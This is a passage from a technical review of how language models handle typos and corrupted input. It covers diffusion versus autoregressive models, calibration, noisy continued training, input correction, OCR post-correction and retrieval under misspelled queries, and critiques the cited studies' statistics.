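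The researchers swapped, deleted or inserted letters, or replaced them with letters from neighboring keys or look-alikes from other alphabets. They applied each of these five kinds of noise at rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. They also deleted, shuffled, repeated or replaced words at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Each of the 32 conditions had 200 items, and the results are averages over three seeds.

| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Average noisy accuracy | Average relative drop |
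|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | LLaDA | 18.5% | 12.8% | 31.9% |
| | LLaMA-3 | 54.5% | 32.3% | 40.8% |
| | Dream | 22.0% | 14.4% | 34.5% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| GSM8K | LLaDA | 62.5% | 43.4% | 30.6% |
| | LLaMA-3 | 46.0% | 24.5% | 47.0% |
| | Dream | 19.0% | 12.1% | 37.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 82.5% | 56.8% | 31.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | LLaDA | 86.0% | 64.3% | 25.2% |
| | LLaMA-3 | 84.0% | 54.2% | 35.4% |
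| | Dream | 81.5% | 64.9% | 20.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 90.0% | 72.0% | 20.0% |

LLaDA had a smaller relative drop than LLaMA-3 on all three tests. Dream had no advantage over Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA or ARC-Challenge and did worse on GSM8K. Yadav and colleagues conclude that robustness to ordinary noise depends on a model's particular weights and training data, and that diffusion training doesn't guarantee it.

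LLaDA's best result is on ARC-Challenge, where it was about as accurate as LLaMA-3 on clean text but 10 points more accurate on noisy text. Its smaller relative drop on TriviaQA has little practical value, because LLaMA-3 answered more noisy questions correctly than LLaDA did clean ones. Qwen2.5 was more accurate than Dream on both clean and noisy text in every test, but Dream lost fewer points each time, so it compares better by absolute drop than by relative drop.

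These averages are for heavy corruption, with noise rates of up to 30%. The noise also made some questions unanswerable. In the paper's example of word deletion, "What is the capital of France?" becomes "What is the of France?", which could just as well be about the currency.

### Overconfidence

Yadav and colleagues also measured confidence, which they define as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. They sorted the answers into 15 groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

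$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, out of $n$ in total. The table gives the average confidence on clean text, followed by the ECE.

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 99.9%, 0.814 | 97.6%, 0.351 | 100.0%, 0.140 |
| LLaMA-3 | 83.7%, 0.292 | 82.1%, 0.362 | 76.8%, 0.077 |
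| Dream | 99.0%, 0.740 | 98.3%, 0.183 | 99.4%, 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5 | 85.2%, 0.535 | 91.1%, 0.131 | 87.3%, 0.118 |

The diffusion models had very high confidence in almost all their answers, including LLaDA's trivia answers, more than 80% of which were wrong. At a noise rate of 30%, their confidence stayed at 93% or above while their accuracy fell sharply. The autoregressive models' confidence fell along with their accuracy, which gave users some warning of errors.

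The confidence scores for autoregressive and diffusion models aren't quite comparable. An autoregressive model computes a token's probability before seeing that token. For the diffusion models, the researchers ran the finished answer through the model with every token visible, but the loss doesn't train predictions at visible positions. When they used the probability LLaDA gave each token as it chose it, LLaDA's average ECE fell from 0.433 to 0.385. That is still about twice LLaMA-3's 0.187, so LLaDA's overconfidence is probably real.

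LLaDA's confidence can still help rank its answers. On ARC-Challenge, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 77% of the time, compared with 52% for LLaMA-3. Filtering answers by confidence would require a separate threshold for each model.

### Problems with Dream's mathematics result

The paper reports Dream's GSM8K results inconsistently. According to the caption of its accuracy graph, both diffusion models kept a higher share of their accuracy than their autoregressive counterparts. But in the results table, Dream's accuracy fell by 37.4% in relative terms, compared with 31.5% for Qwen2.5, and the significance test is consistent with the table.

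A bigger problem is that Dream's clean accuracy was 19.0%, while its developers reported 81.0% in *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The other three models also scored below their published results, but by 9 to 32 points, compared with 62 for Dream.

The calibration results suggest a mistake. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. With a confidence of 98.3% and an ECE of 0.183, Dream must have answered at least 80% of the clean GSM8K questions correctly. The calibration and accuracy results therefore can't describe the same answers. According to an appendix, Dream's default settings, which fill blanks in random order, reduce scores on long answers by a factor of three to four. Since 19.0% is about a quarter of 81.0%, the accuracy figures probably come from a run with those settings.

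The main experiment also corrupted the whole prompt, including the instructions for formatting the answer. In a smaller test, Yadav and colleagues corrupted only the question, using three kinds of noise at 20%. Dream's relative drop on GSM8K was then smaller than Qwen2.5's (38.3% versus 46.0%), reversing their ranking in the main experiment. LLaDA's advantage over LLaMA-3 on GSM8K shrank from 16.4 percentage points to 3.9.

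In this smaller test, neither diffusion model had a larger relative drop than its counterpart on any task. The Dream comparison used only 50 items, too few to show that Dream is more robust, but the results leave hardly any support for the claim that Dream is less robust on mathematics.

### Which pair is the closer test of diffusion training

Ye and colleagues started Dream from the weights of Qwen2.5, kept the architecture, and continued training with the diffusion objective on 580 billion tokens. The two models therefore share most of their training history and almost certainly split misspelled words into the same tokens.

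LLaDA and LLaMA-3 have much less in common. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for LLaMA-3. LLaDA also has its own tokenizer, with 126,464 entries to LLaMA-3's 128,000, although Yadav and colleagues describe the tokenizers as the same.

Comparing Dream with Qwen2.5 is thus the closer test of diffusion training, and it doesn't show the clear advantage that LLaDA had. LLaDA's lead could come from its data, its tokenizer or its instruction tuning. The tokenizer is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because LLaDA also lost less under noise that affects whole words. Tao and colleagues found that such noise changes far fewer tokens.

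However, Dream may be too similar to Qwen2.5 to show what diffusion training can do. Only about 3% of its combined training tokens came from the diffusion stage. Piskorz and colleagues found that Dream generally did better when the relevant information was to the left of the blank, as one might expect from a converted autoregressive model. Dream also lost only 6 to 8 points of accuracy when they added about 20 unneeded blanks after the prompt, while LLaDA's accuracy kept falling as they added more. A model trained by diffusion from the start could therefore behave differently from Dream.

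The two models also differ in their later training. Dream had only supervised fine-tuning, while Qwen2.5 had reinforcement learning as well.

A better test could use two models that Nie and colleagues have already trained, a LLaDA model and an autoregressive model. Each has about 1.5 billion parameters, and both use the same architecture, vocabulary and data. Nie and colleagues compared them on standard benchmarks, and adding typos to those benchmarks would come much closer to isolating the effect of the training objective.

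### Whether 32 conditions are independent evidence

Yadav and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the 32 noise conditions. By this method, LLaDA's advantage is significant on all three tests. Dream's disadvantage on GSM8K is 5.9 percentage points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.2.

These intervals show how much the result might change with other kinds of noise, but not with other questions. All 32 conditions use the same 200 items, and all 32 relative drops for a model depend on the same clean score. On TriviaQA, LLaDA's clean score comes from 37 correct answers. With 33 correct answers and the same noisy scores, its average relative drop would have been about 22% instead of 32%, and all 32 comparisons would have shifted in its favor. Some conditions are also nearly the same, such as swapped letters at 20% and at 30%.

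Paired intervals computed by resampling the questions would be more suitable. With these intervals, LLaDA's advantages on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge would probably remain significant because they are large. Dream's disadvantage on GSM8K would probably not remain significant, because it is based on 38 correct answers to clean prompts.

Testing more conditions or questions would still leave only two model pairs. One pair in which the diffusion model has no advantage is enough to show that diffusion training doesn't guarantee robustness, but two pairs are too few to show that it has no effect.

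### Whether models detect corrupted words

To find out why noise lowers accuracy, Yadav and colleagues tested whether a model's internal vectors indicate which tokens are corrupted. They collected these vectors from 17 layers and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to separate corrupted tokens from clean ones. In the best layer, the probe was right between 93.8% and 98.6% of the time for all four models, on four combinations of noise and dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

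The researchers conclude that the models detect the corruption and that the failure probably occurs later, when they generate the answer. But a vector could mark a misspelling such as "lnaguage" as unusual without containing enough information to recover the intended word. Detection may also be easy, since misspellings often break into rare fragments and a Cyrillic letter has a different token from its Latin look-alike. In Dream, the signal was strongest in the early layers, which fits this explanation.

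The probe also can't explain LLaDA's advantage, because it worked about equally well on LLaMA-3. None of these models has separate parts for reading and writing, so even a precise probe couldn't trace the failure to one or the other.

Yadav and colleagues add that the autoregressive models shifted their attention in response to noise and the diffusion models did not, although they couldn't measure attention in the diffusion models. They acknowledge that the probe results are only correlational and suggest activation patching as a next step. This method copies internal vectors from a clean run into a noisy one to see which of them restore the right answer.

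### Masking suspicious words in the prompt

A diffusion model can fill blanks, so it might repair its own prompt. Yadav and colleagues tried this with LLaDA:

1. Mask each prompt token in turn and record the probability that the model gives to the original token.
2. Replace the suspicious tokens with blanks.
3. Let the model fill the blanks.
4. Answer the repaired prompt as usual.

They tested several ways of choosing the tokens, including one that used an external spell-checker. The results are for GSM8K with a 15% rate of keyboard typos. LLaDA's accuracy on prompts without typos was 62.5%.

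| Tokens masked | Average number changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.5% |
| The 2 least probable | 1.0 | 50.0% |
| The 10 least probable | 4.6 | 48.0% |
| All with a probability below 10% | 17.5 | 39.5% |
| All with a probability below 50% | 23.0 | 28.5% |
| Those flagged with the spell-checker | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The best result was only one question better than no repair, and accuracy fell further as the model replaced more tokens based on its own probabilities. Low probability is a poor sign of a typo, because correct names and numbers are also hard to predict. If the method masks the number of apples in a problem, the model cannot recover it from the remaining text. The spell-checker similarly flagged valid names and mathematical variables.

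Yadav and colleagues also report that the model gave some corrupted tokens very high probabilities, possibly because a misspelled word often spans several tokens, and masking one leaves the rest of the misspelling visible. The repair also has to fill each blank with exactly one token. If "applle" is split into "app", "l" and "le", and the method masks only the "l", no replacement can produce "apple".

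The experiment shows only that these repairs were poor. The researchers take the failure as further evidence that the problem lies in generating the answer, but a perfect repair would give the model the clean prompt and restore the lost 13 points.

The probe might find typos better than the model's probabilities do, but it would still flag many correct tokens. Suppose that 10 of the 100 tokens in a prompt are corrupted and the probe classifies 95% of both corrupted and correct tokens accurately. It would then flag about 9.5 corrupted tokens and 4.5 correct ones, so almost a third of the tokens it masked would be correct.

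## Adapting an existing model or correcting its input

BART and masked diffusion models learn mainly by filling gaps, which does little to prepare them for misspelled words. Someone who already has a model can handle typos more directly by training it further on misspelled text or by correcting the input before it reaches the model. Both usually take fewer resources than switching to a byte-level model.

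### How noisy continued training works

Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025), in *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts*, developed a method for autoregressive models that uses ordinary web documents.

1. A program leaves about half of the documents clean. For each of the others, it draws a severity at random between 0 and 100% of words.
2. It corrupts words at that rate. Each corrupted word gets an extra letter, loses a letter, has one letter replaced, or has two letters swapped.
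3. The original model reads the clean document, and the model being trained reads the noisy one.
4. At each word that is still clean, the training moves the new model's next-token probabilities toward the original model's.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\sum_{v} P_{\text{original}}(v \mid \text{clean text before } j)\,\log P_{\text{new}}(v \mid \text{noisy text before } j)$$

Here $j$ runs over the $N$ tokens that belong to clean words, and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary.

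Suppose the noisy text is "The ferry laeves at noon". After "The ferry leaves at", the original model gives probabilities for various times and places that could come next. The new model learns to give the same probabilities after "The ferry laeves at". The loss skips "laeves" itself, because training the model to predict it would teach it to write typos.

The researchers trained each model on about 64 million tokens with a single GPU. LLaMA-3's original training used more than 200,000 times as many tokens. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Switching off the added weights restores the original model, so one copy in memory can supply both sets of predictions.

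Copying the original model's predictions was essential. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy at sorting news stories into four topics after different kinds of training.

| Further training | Clean text | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Ordinary next-token training on clean text | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Ordinary next-token training on noisy text | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Noisy text, skipping corrupted words | 63.3% | 48.5% |
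| Noisy text, skipping corrupted words and copying the original model | 83.8% | 80.7% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so a model that scores 4.3% has probably stopped producing valid labels. Even training on clean text lowered accuracy by 14 points, which the researchers attribute to small training batches. The comparison therefore shows that training with their loss function is much more stable under these settings, but ordinary training on noisy text might still work under better ones.

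### How much accuracy the training recovers

Kojima and colleagues tested five models on movie reviews in which half of the words had an error. These are the results for a mixture of the four kinds of noise used in training.

| Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | Noisy accuracy, before → after | Absolute drop, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 62.4% → 64.5% | 50.7% → 55.1% | 11.7 → 9.4 points |
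| Pythia 2.8B | 88.1% → 90.0% | 77.1% → 81.7% | 11.0 → 8.3 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 93.0% → 93.0% | 88.9% → 90.8% | 4.1 → 2.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | 95.2% → 94.9% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 4.4 → 1.3 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.6% → 94.6% | 90.9% → 93.0% | 3.7 → 1.6 points |

The stronger models gained fewer points, which the researchers attribute to their having lost less to begin with. But they recovered a larger share of what they had lost. Training removed 70% of Mistral's drop and 57% of Llama 3's, compared with about 20% of GPT-2 XL's and 25% of Pythia's. GPT-2 XL is a poor test because its accuracy on noisy input was barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

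Swapped letters reduced performance the most in all five models, and training helped most with them, by 2.4 to 5.4 points. With deleted letters, the gain ranged from 0.2 points for Mistral to 3.9 for Pythia.

The researchers also tested the models on three changes that were not in the training: a hyphen inside a word, a capital letter inside a word, and a masked letter. On a mixture of these, the models gained 0 to 3.1 points across the movie reviews and news topics, compared with 1.9 to 5.8 points on the mixture of changes used in training. Pythia got slightly worse at classifying news with hyphens inside words or masked letters. All three changes affect single words, so the test gives little evidence of how the models handle missing words or scrambled word order.

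Real misspellings are the more important test. The researchers replaced up to half of the words in four classification datasets with human misspellings from a published list. Accuracy rose in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the average change across all 20 was a gain of 2.0 points. Most of the gains are within the margin of error for tests of about 1,000 items, but so many gains are unlikely to be chance.

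The benefit of training can be larger when the model generates text. Noise in news articles lowered the ROUGE-1 score of Mistral's summaries from 35.8 to 30.8, and training raised the score on noisy articles to 35.1. Llama 3 regained only 1.8 of the 4.8 points it had lost, and GPT-2 XL got worse. These results come from 200 articles.

On clean text, accuracy on six standard English benchmarks changed by between −0.8 and +1.1 points, with no clear pattern. The training text was all English, so other languages are worth checking separately. Gemma lost accuracy in all four languages of PAWS-X, which tests whether a model can tell if two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing. The largest loss, 2.1 points in Spanish, could still be due to chance.

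### Which synthetic errors help with real ones

Belinkov and Bisk found that training on synthetic noise hardly helped with natural errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* got a better result with a different mixture of synthetic noise. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance of each of four changes. The table gives BLEU scores for German text with natural errors in 39% of the words. The score on clean text was 34.2.

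| Noise in training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Substitutions only | 12.0 |
| Swaps only | 14.0 |
| Insertions only | 15.0 |
| Deletions only | 17.4 |
| All four | 23.3 |
| All except deletions | 15.0 |

Deletions matter most, but Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise included neither deletions nor insertions. The rows for single noise types understate the effect each type can have, because only 10% of the words were noisy in that training, compared with 40% for the full mixture.

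Training on real typos instead did about as badly as training on clean text. The researchers suspect that their list of typos had too little variety to teach a general skill. This suggests training on many randomly generated errors and keeping the real ones for testing.

### Different kinds of noise and dialects

Dialect spelling breaks up words in a similar way to corruption, although the writer intends it. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, trained Llama-2-7B further on standard German, Italian and Arabic, then tested it on dialects of each. They froze the trained model and fitted a simple classifier to its internal vectors, using only standard-language examples. They averaged the results over three training seeds.

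The researchers compared the original model with five kinds of further training. Dialect scores rose in 43 of 45 comparisons, and character noise gave the best score on six of nine tasks. The table shows gains averaged over the nine tasks, some scored by accuracy and others by F1.

| Further training on | Average gain on dialects |
|---|---|
| Clean text | 2.8 points |
| Text split into unusual tokens | 2.2 points |
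| Text with some tokens replaced at random | 2.8 points |
| Text with sound changes typical of dialects | 2.7 points |
| Text with character noise | 4.3 points |

Training on clean text produced about two thirds of the gain that training on character noise did. Researchers comparing only the original model with the noise-trained one would have attributed all 4.3 points to the noise, so it is worth including a clean-text control with the same number of training steps.

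Srivastava and Chiang argue that the methods work through different mechanisms. With character noise, task performance improved more where the model's vectors for a dialect sentence and its standard version had moved closer together (a correlation of 0.81), but the improvement was unrelated to how well the model predicted text. With clean text, unusual splits and replaced tokens, improvement correlated weakly with better text prediction (about 0.4).

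That fits the idea that character noise teaches a model to represent two spellings of a word alike, while the other methods mostly teach it more of the language. But the evidence is weak. Judging by the p-values, the 0.81 correlation comes from about 11 comparisons and the weaker correlations from about 32. An experiment that blocked one of the mechanisms would be more convincing.

### Early systems for repairing text

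The other route is to leave the model alone and repair its input. Soper, Fujimoto and Yu (2021), in *BART for Post-Correction of OCR Newspaper Text*, fine-tuned BART on 38,975 English sentences from scanned newspapers and books, paired with correct transcriptions. Training took about two hours on one GPU. The paper reports a 29.4% improvement in character accuracy, using this formula:

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{\text{errors before} - \text{errors after}}{\text{length of the correct text}}$$

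By that formula, more than 29% of the characters must have been wrong before correction. This is hard to believe, because a later version of the same collection, which left out the worst passages, had errors in only 3% of characters. More likely, the fine-tuned model removed about 29% of the errors.

Without fine-tuning, BART made the text 7.6% worse, which supports the earlier argument that its pre-training doesn't teach it to correct spelling. The fine-tuned model reliably repaired common words but not names. In one sentence it corrected "ar.d" to "and" but didn't correct "Kalaniita Bay" to "Kalamita Bay".

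Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, dealt with irrelevant material that gets into a document, such as web addresses or lines of code. Their method needs no examples of the noise. It averages the summarizer's internal vectors over each sentence to get $z$ and computes

$$S(z) = D_{\text{task}}(z) - D_{\text{web}}(z)$$

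The two terms measure how far $z$ is from typical sentences in the summarizer's training data and from typical web sentences. A high $S$ means the sentence looks out of place. The method deletes every sentence whose score is above the 99th percentile of scores for clean sentences.

In the best case, filtering raised a small model's ROUGE-1 score on news articles with added emojis from 31.8 to 42.9, compared with 43.4 without the emojis. In the worst case, on another news dataset, code lowered the score from 44.5 to 36.7, and filtering lowered it further to 33.6. When less than about 70% of the deleted text was noise, summaries usually got worse, even if the filter caught nearly all the noise. The experiments used a single random draw of noise.

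The 99th-percentile threshold also deletes 1% of clean sentences by design. If these deletions were independent, a clean article of 30 sentences would have a 26% chance of losing at least one. Filtering is unsuitable for typos because deleting a misspelled sentence removes its information along with the error.

### Asking a language model to rewrite the input

Current language models can often repair text without special training. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues tested this in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), using GSM8K questions with dense character noise, which is far heavier than ordinary typos but keeps all of the original text. In one setup they told the model to clean the question before solving it, and in another they also showed it one worked example.

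| Prompt | Qwen3-30B, non-thinking mode | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy question only | 43.4% | 10.0% |
| With an instruction to clean the text | 66.0% | 16.2% |
| With one example | 78.8% | 50.8% |
| Clean question | 94.1% | 93.6% |

The paper's text gives 78.8% as a result for thinking mode, but its table lists it under non-thinking mode. The instruction alone helped Qwen a lot and Llama only a little, so a prompt that works for one model may not work for another.

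A rewrite helps only if it is correct. With the example in the prompt, 12.4% of Qwen3-30B's responses contained a faulty rewrite. Qwen answered 40% of those questions correctly, compared with 85% when the rewrite was correct. Without any instruction, it answered 28% correctly when its rewrite was faulty and 33% when it did not rewrite the question. These gaps arise partly because the questions that are hardest to rewrite are also hard to solve. Qwen also helped judge its own rewrites, so the counts may contain errors.

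In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) directly compared rewriting with a form of training. They altered the instructions for three classification tasks but not the texts to be classified. One training method taught the model to give altered and original instructions similar internal vectors. The table shows relative drops, averaged over Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large.

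| Remedy | Misspelled words | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Training to match internal vectors | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Rewriting by the unmodified model | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Repeated rewriting by a model fine-tuned for it | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Masking and refilling words to make the text more probable | 11.0% | 18.2% |

Simply asking a model to rewrite misspelled input removed about four fifths of the loss, much more than the training did. When words had been replaced, training to match vectors did slightly better than a simple rewrite. Masking and refilling increased the loss, as did most attempts to mask suspicious words in LLaDA's prompts.

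These alterations were attacks chosen to do as much harm as possible, so the drops are larger than random typos would cause. Instructions are also easy to correct, because the same few sentences apply to every item and a person can proofread them once. The training method differs from Kojima and colleagues' method, which might have done better.

Adapting the model and correcting its input can be combined. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) trained a small coding model further on noisy problems while also asking it to clean them. Without the cleaning step, results were 2.1% to 3.1% lower on average, and in some cases the trained model did worse than the original.

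### Cost

Noisy training is done once per model and adds no computation to each answer. But it requires access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial systems don't have. It also has to be repeated for every new model.

Rewriting the corrupted input before answering works with any model but adds text to every response. The addition is trivial for a 50-token question, but to summarize a 3,000-token document in 200 tokens, the model would have to write 3,200 tokens instead of 200. A smaller model could correct the input with less compute, but would probably make more mistakes.

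A reasoning model may not need a separate correction step. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) report that letting a model reason before answering recovered almost all of the loss from keyboard errors, while lightweight further training did not remove that loss. This conflicts with the GPT-5.4 results described earlier, where typos lowered accuracy more with reasoning on, so the effect of reasoning needs testing for each model.

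### Over-correction of names and codes

A model trained on noisy text still receives the original input, whereas a corrector replaces it. If the corrector turns an unusual surname into a common one, the answering model cannot recover the original. The same applies to product codes, variable names and old spellings. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), a language model changed the correct Latin "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". Correction increased the number of wrong characters in the output of every scanning system in that study.

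A corrector could also guess at missing words. If it turned "What is the of France?" into "What is the capital of France?", the answering model would treat that guess as the user's question.

Broader rewriting lowers accuracy more than correcting spelling does. Hu and colleagues simulated tools that tidy dictated questions before sending them to a model. On GSM8K, an untidied conversational version lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, a version with tighter wording by 6.6, and a compressed version by 26.3. A corrector should therefore be told to fix only spelling and to keep the wording, names and numbers.

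Simple safeguards include leaving words with digits or underscores unchanged, rejecting a correction if it changes the length too much, and giving the answering model both the original and corrected text. The last happens automatically when a model rewrites the question as part of its own response, because the original stays in the prompt.

### Unfamiliar noise

Neither adapting the model nor correcting its input is reliable on every kind of noise. Training on noisy text helped less with kinds of noise it hadn't included, and the translation models trained on typos did no better on social media text, which differs from standard writing mainly in vocabulary and style.

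A general language model can correct a particular kind of error without being trained on it, but it must be proficient in the language. In *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025), GPT-4o reduced the word error rate of scanned English text by 59.1% and Llama-3.1-70B by 46.3%. No open model in the study improved the Finnish text. Correction also works poorly when the text is too damaged. When Zhuo and colleagues doubled the amount of noise, Qwen3-30B's accuracy was only 20.8% even with the example in the prompt.

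The best correctors now combine both kinds of preparation. In *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026) compared systems on scanned text in English, French and German. Their preference score is the share of passages a system improved minus the share it made worse.

| System | Character error rate | Preference score |
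|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.26% | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 1.76% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek and Gemma 3, prompt only | 1.06% | 0.70 |
| Mistral Small 3, with further training on historical text and fine-tuning | 0.50% | 0.90 |

The winning system also checked its corrections and retried those it flagged as suspicious up to three times, which reduced the flagged share from 42% to 6%. The scoring ignored punctuation and capitalization, so it wouldn't detect a changed capital or missing hyphen in a code such as "aB-7".

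### Detecting harm to clean inputs

Because most real inputs contain no typos, even a small loss on clean text can cancel the gain on misspelled text. At the 9% typo rate in the WhatsApp study, a 0.5-point loss on clean queries would cancel a 5-point gain on misspelled ones.

An evaluator can first check a separate corrector without an answer key by running it on several thousand clean inputs and counting how many it changes. If the rest of the prompt stays the same, the corrector can affect only the answers to inputs it changed, so one that changes 0.3% of clean inputs can lower clean accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. The evaluator can then read the changed inputs to see what went wrong.

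The clean set should include text that looks like an error, such as rare names, codes, dialect and foreign words. It should also include questions about spelling. If a user asks whether "recieve" is correct and the corrector changes it to "receive", the model will wrongly answer yes.

This limit doesn't apply to a retrained model or to a prompt that asks for a rewrite, because either can change the answer to any question. The evaluator therefore has to compare accuracy on clean inputs with and without the remedy. Zhuo and colleagues give clean accuracy only without the cleaning instruction, so their results can't show whether the instruction lowers it. Agrawal and colleagues tested clean instructions and found negligible differences.

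Small losses are hard to detect this way. Hu and colleagues ran the same clean questions twice, with the model always choosing the most probable token, and 7.5% of the answers still flipped because of small numerical differences in computation. With that much variation, detecting a half-point loss with 80% power would take about 23,500 clean questions. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 1.7 points.

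Some scores can also hide the harm a system does. In the scanning competition, a system that used Qwen3-8B had a preference score of 0.60 on French text, so it improved most passages. But it raised the overall character error rate from 1.76% to 1.85%, because the damage to a minority of passages outweighed the small improvements.

Srivastava and Chiang use a net repair rate, which they describe as the share of wrong answers that training corrects minus the share of right answers that it spoils. Because the two shares come from groups of different sizes, the rate can be positive even when accuracy falls. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 clean questions correctly, and training corrects 25 of the 50 wrong answers but spoils 38 right ones. The net repair rate is 50% minus 4%, or 46%, but accuracy has fallen by 1.3 points. Reporting the two counts, 25 corrected and 38 spoiled, shows the loss.

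## When retrieval reduces the loss and when it adds to it

Retrieval gives a model a second source for the answer, but it also adds a step that can fail. The user's question may contain typos, the documents may contain errors, or the search may return documents that don't help. These problems affect different parts of the system, so an evaluator should test them separately.

### Hits and misses

A hit means that the search returned the passage needed to answer the question. Overall accuracy is then

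$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{hit}) \cdot A_{\text{hit}} + P(\text{miss}) \cdot A_{\text{miss}}$$

where $A_{\text{hit}}$ and $A_{\text{miss}}$ are the model's accuracy after a hit and after a miss. Here is an invented example in which only the question contains typos.

| | Clean questions | Questions with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 65% |
| Accuracy after a hit | 85% | 82% |
| Accuracy after a miss | 35% | 25% |
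| Overall accuracy with retrieval | 75% | 62% |
| Accuracy without retrieval | 45% | 33% |

The clean figure is $0.80 \cdot 0.85 + 0.20 \cdot 0.35 = 0.75$, and the noisy one is $0.65 \cdot 0.82 + 0.35 \cdot 0.25 = 0.62$. Retrieval reduces the relative drop from 27% to 17%, but the absolute drop is 13 points with retrieval and 12 without it. Whether retrieval appears to make the system more robust therefore depends on which drop is reported, but users who make typos are much better off with retrieval either way.

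The formula also divides the 13-point loss into three parts. The hit rate fell by 15 points, and on clean questions accuracy is 50 points higher after a hit than after a miss, so the lost hits account for $0.15 \cdot 0.50$, or 7.5 points. Worse answers after a hit account for another 2 points, and worse answers after a miss account for the remaining 3.5.

Most of the loss therefore comes from the search. If a better search system kept the hit rate at 76% despite the typos, overall accuracy would be 68% and the drop would be only about 7 points. In this example, retrieval reduces the absolute drop as long as the hit rate with typos stays above about 67%.

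Adding typos changes which questions produce retrieval hits. If typos cause misses mainly on questions about obscure subjects, the questions that still produce hits are easier, and accuracy after a hit could rise even though the model handles each question slightly worse. An evaluator can avoid this by giving the model the same correct passages with the clean and misspelled versions of each question.

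### How typos affect the search

Keyword search methods, such as the widely used BM25, rank documents by the words they share with the question and give rare words more weight, so a typo in a rare word like "Iceland" removes the most useful match. A dense retriever instead turns the question and every passage into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A typo changes the question's tokens, which moves its vector.

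Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, measured both effects. They replaced letters with ones from neighboring keys in 10% or 25% of a question's words and made five versions of each question. The table shows the percentage of relevant passages that appeared in the first five results for the dense retriever BGE and for BM25. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, HotpotQA contains questions that require several passages, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions.

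| Questions | Search | Clean | Typos in 10% of words | Typos in 25% | Relative drop at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | BGE | 71.8 | 62.9 | 47.8 | 34% |
| | BM25 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 41.9 | 31% |
| Natural Questions | BGE | 64.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 | 47% |
| | BM25 | 35.9 | 25.9 | 17.1 | 52% |
| BioASQ | BGE | 36.1 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 23% |
| | BM25 | 45.2 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 34% |

The results don't support a general rule that keyword search copes better with typos, although the researchers conclude that it does. BM25 lost less than BGE on HotpotQA, but on BioASQ it lost more, both in points and as a share of its clean score. On Natural Questions it lost fewer points but a larger share. A second version of BM25, which also searched the documents' titles, lost a slightly larger share than BGE on HotpotQA.

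Errors probably harm retrieval more when a question is short, because fewer other words are left to search with. In *QE-RAG* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), all the search systems lost a larger share of their hits on Natural Questions, where questions average 9.4 words, than on HotpotQA, where they average 16.4.

Support tickets are much longer queries. *RAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system that finds solved technical-support cases similar to an open one. The query is the first 30% or 60% of the open case's messages, and whole cases average about 2,800 tokens. The researchers swapped neighboring letters in 2% of the words with five or more letters and compared their system with ordinary retrieval on the same queries.

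| Change to the query | Share of case used | RAFT: change in hits | Ordinary retrieval: change in hits | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light typos | 30% | −0.1 points | −0.2 points | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.7) |
| Light typos | 60% | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.3 (−1.1 to 0.4) |
| One unrelated message | 30% | −11.1 | −25.9 | 14.8 (11.5 to 18.1) |
| One unrelated message | 60% | −9.4 | −49.3 | 39.9 (35.7 to 44.1) |

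For typos, both intervals for the difference between the two systems include zero and stay within about one point of it, so any difference in robustness to typos this light is small. The paper gives no interval for the effect of typos on either system alone. The unrelated message did far more damage, since it can steer the search toward a different problem. The test measured only whether the system found a matching case, not the answers a model would write.

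### Passages that move down the ranking

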